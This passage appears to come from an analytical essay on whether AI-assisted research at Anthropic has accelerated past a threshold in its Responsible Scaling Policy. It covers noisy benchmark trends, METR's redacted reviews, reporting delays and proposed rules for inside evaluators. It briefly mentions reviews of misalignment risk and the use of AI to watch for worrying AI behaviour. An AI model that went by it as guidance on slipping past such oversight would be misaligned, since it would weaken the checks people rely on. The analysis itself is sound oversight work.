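Gradual changes are also harder to see at first. Suppose uplift starts at 1 and grows fourfold a year, while experiment compute stays on its old trend. Under Greenblatt's rule, the models are only one point above the old trend after six months, although researchers are twice as productive. After a year, uplift is 4 and the difference in slope is 1.4 standard errors. The difference passes two standard errors only after 14 months, when uplift is 5, which is six months before uplift reaches 10.

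Even these estimates are optimistic, because the analyst in the example knows the old slope and the date of the change. Real analysts have to estimate both.

### One unusual model

In April 2026, Anthropic had to judge from only one unusual model, Mythos Preview, whether its AECI trend had changed. It calculated how much steeper the trend had become for two possible starting dates. If the new trend began with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the slope had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the slope had risen from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The higher figure depends on little more than the gap between two models released two months apart. In the example above, a slope drawn through two such models has a standard error of 25 points a year.

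Anthropic attributed the jump to human research rather than to AI, without giving details.

It was also unclear whether progress had sped up or had jumped with one unusually good model and then returned to its old pace. After a single jump, later models would stay the same distance above the old trend, whereas if the pace had increased, the distance would keep growing. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was only 1 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 was a less capable model, and Anthropic had probably had little time to use Mythos Preview in building it.

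That spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that it was too early to tell. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two. But when others converted its score to Epoch AI's public scale and compared it with models from every company, it was on the trend that had begun in 2024. Todd thought the result was most likely either a fluke, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up, or the product of an unusual amount of training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times larger.

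Like Greenblatt, Todd thought AI was not yet helping researchers enough to have caused the jump, but that was itself in dispute.

Todd also listed signs to watch over the next three months, including whether the next models were above trend and whether chips kept getting more expensive to rent. Rental prices had risen 30 per cent in four months, although they usually fell by about 30 per cent a year. The rise could mean better algorithms were making each chip more valuable, but it could also mean more people wanted coding agents.

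Epoch AI published its more formal comparison of curves in April. It fitted each curve to the scores up to a given date, checked how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added the next model and repeated. It also left out models one at a time to see whether a different curve would do best. The 2024 acceleration showed clearly on three of four measures. But even about two years later, several curves fitted almost equally well, so Epoch AI could not say exactly how fast the new trend was. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A test of this kind could reveal little about a change that might have begun only five months earlier.

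### The June comparison

Mythos 5, released on 9 June, gave Anthropic its first chance to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) scores the model at 161.3 points (range 157.3 to 165.4) and Mythos Preview at 158.9. Both models were about the same distance above the old trend. Anthropic concluded that its models had jumped once and then continued to improve at the old rate.

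The data were too noisy for a firm conclusion. The two models came out nine weeks apart. In that time, scores would rise 2.7 points at the old pace of 15.5 points a year, or 5 points at 28.8 a year. The actual gain of 2.4 points was closer to the old pace, but each score could have been wrong by three or four points, which is more than the difference between the two predictions. Anthropic's later models fit a lasting acceleration better.

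Anthropic also relied on internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research. It said they showed a speedup well short of a doubling, but it did not publish most of them. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR therefore could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model roughly on trend, partly because of a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic.

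Faulty tests can distort a trend too. In June, Anthropic found that its test of how much a model can speed up AI training had been running on different types of processor. When it reran the test on identical hardware, Sonnet 4.6's score rose by 59 per cent, while Opus 4.5's hardly changed.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

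Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Brinsa reports that the company thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR reviewed both versions and published its conclusions on 5 November. It calculated the speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than two" was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative, since nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

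METR's review also shows how delays add up. It covered Anthropic's research as of 15 July, but the public couldn't read it until 16 weeks later, and by then the company had released newer models.

Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz reports that the company put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in late September, in its documentation for Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the documentation for a Haiku model. METR estimated 1.9 in November. Anthropic's lower figure from April, 1.86, was close to this, but there were too few models for anyone to have known that it was a better guide than 4.3.

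### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

The exact speed-up matters because Anthropic has committed itself to further precautions at a particular level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, contains its rules for managing severe risks from AI. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the early-warning threshold for automated research. One is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" an acceleration that meets these conditions:

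- The company makes two years' worth of progress in one year. It measures this against the progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and against the fastest sustained progress it has achieved without such help.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

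The doubling is in the pace of progress, so it is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity.

| Who judged | When | What they judged | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June | Mythos 5 | Not crossed |
| Anthropic | August | Research up to 15 July | Speed-up below two |
| METR | 5 November | Research up to 15 July | Plausibly crossed |
| Cotra | 6 November | Progress up to October | Already crossed |
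| Anthropic | 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed, but uncertain |
| Anthropic | 10 November | Expected future models and overall progress | Crossed |

METR's conclusion about July is weaker than the table may suggest. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

Cotra bases her judgement on METR's main assessment, whose findings match the main conditions. But METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and the policy may require a different comparison. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. For example, a company that now gains 29 points a year is progressing almost twice as fast as its earlier average of 15, but only 1.6 times as fast as its earlier best sustained pace of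 18.

The condition about AI's role is easier to meet. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI's help, but even that could count as "a substantial part". People who disagree about what caused most of the speed-up could therefore agree that this condition has been met.

On 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold by itself. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the second was based on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Cotra and Anthropic now agree that the threshold has been crossed, but Cotra thinks the doubling has already happened, and Anthropic's determination does not depend on that.

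A company that uses expectations can act before a slow measurement confirms the change. The measurement alone could leave the question open for a long time. METR's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 around an estimate of 1.9. If future intervals have the same proportions, Anthropic could be confident of a doubling only if the estimate reached about 2.5, and could rule one out only if the estimate was below about 1.4. Between those values, the answer depends on whether the company has to prove that the threshold has been crossed or that it has not.

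But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Its forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not publish.

Crossing the threshold has limited consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy, says Anthropic commits to pursue relevant goals from its published safety roadmap. These include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for security threats or worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

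### What people outside the company miss

Anthropic warned in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that it had already been late to recognise one.

People outside the company see only the models that Anthropic releases, and only from the day of release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August Risk Report disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to release. A model like this can still help the company's researchers build the next one.

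Late data are a bigger problem than missing data. If outsiders in the earlier example see only every second model, the difference in slope after a year is still 3.5 standard errors, compared with 4.1 for someone who sees every model. But if outsiders see every score three months late, they recognise the change three months later.

METR has worked with Anthropic on quite different terms, and each arrangement left something out.

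For a review published in September, METR (2026) received answers to a questionnaire and scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1 and other models, and interviewed one employee. It could also test Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. This was enough for a preliminary assessment of one model, and METR had to rely mainly on what Anthropic told it. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

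Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the internal version of the August report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

The 11-week investigation gave METR far more data, but Brinsa quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions leave readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". So other researchers cannot check whether the redacted evidence would have let them recognise the change sooner.

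Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the full assessment from Anthropic. If legislators kept it confidential, they could see the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors. But a subpoena would provide past data only once, and an acceleration could continue afterward.

### Rules that need an early warning

Evaluators who work inside a company permanently could avoid much of the delay. They could see each model's scores when the company's researchers start using it, instead of waiting for a release or negotiating a new investigation. But they would still need several models to confirm a change in the trend. The public would learn of the change promptly only if the evaluators were free to publish their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic is willing to accept such evaluators even if other companies do not, but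 will deliberately slow its development only if the whole industry does.

In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed laws for leading AI companies. The laws would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let governments block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

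Such a wait would come too late if it began only after an index confirmed an acceleration. In the example, confirmation takes about eight months, during which the company finishes four new models and can use each to build the next. The rule would have to apply to each model as soon as it was ready, before most employees could use it.

Regulators would therefore have to decide from a single model's results whether it was much stronger than the last. In the example, a model that made in two months the progress that used to take six would score 7.5 points higher than the last. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 4.2 points, and the gain is only 1.8 times that. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty with more tests, or accept some false alarms.

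At twice the old pace, a company that had to wait 90 days because of a false alarm could lose as much progress as it used to make in six months. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to argue that a new model was not much more capable. Regulators who waited for clearer evidence would lose the time that the rule was meant to provide.
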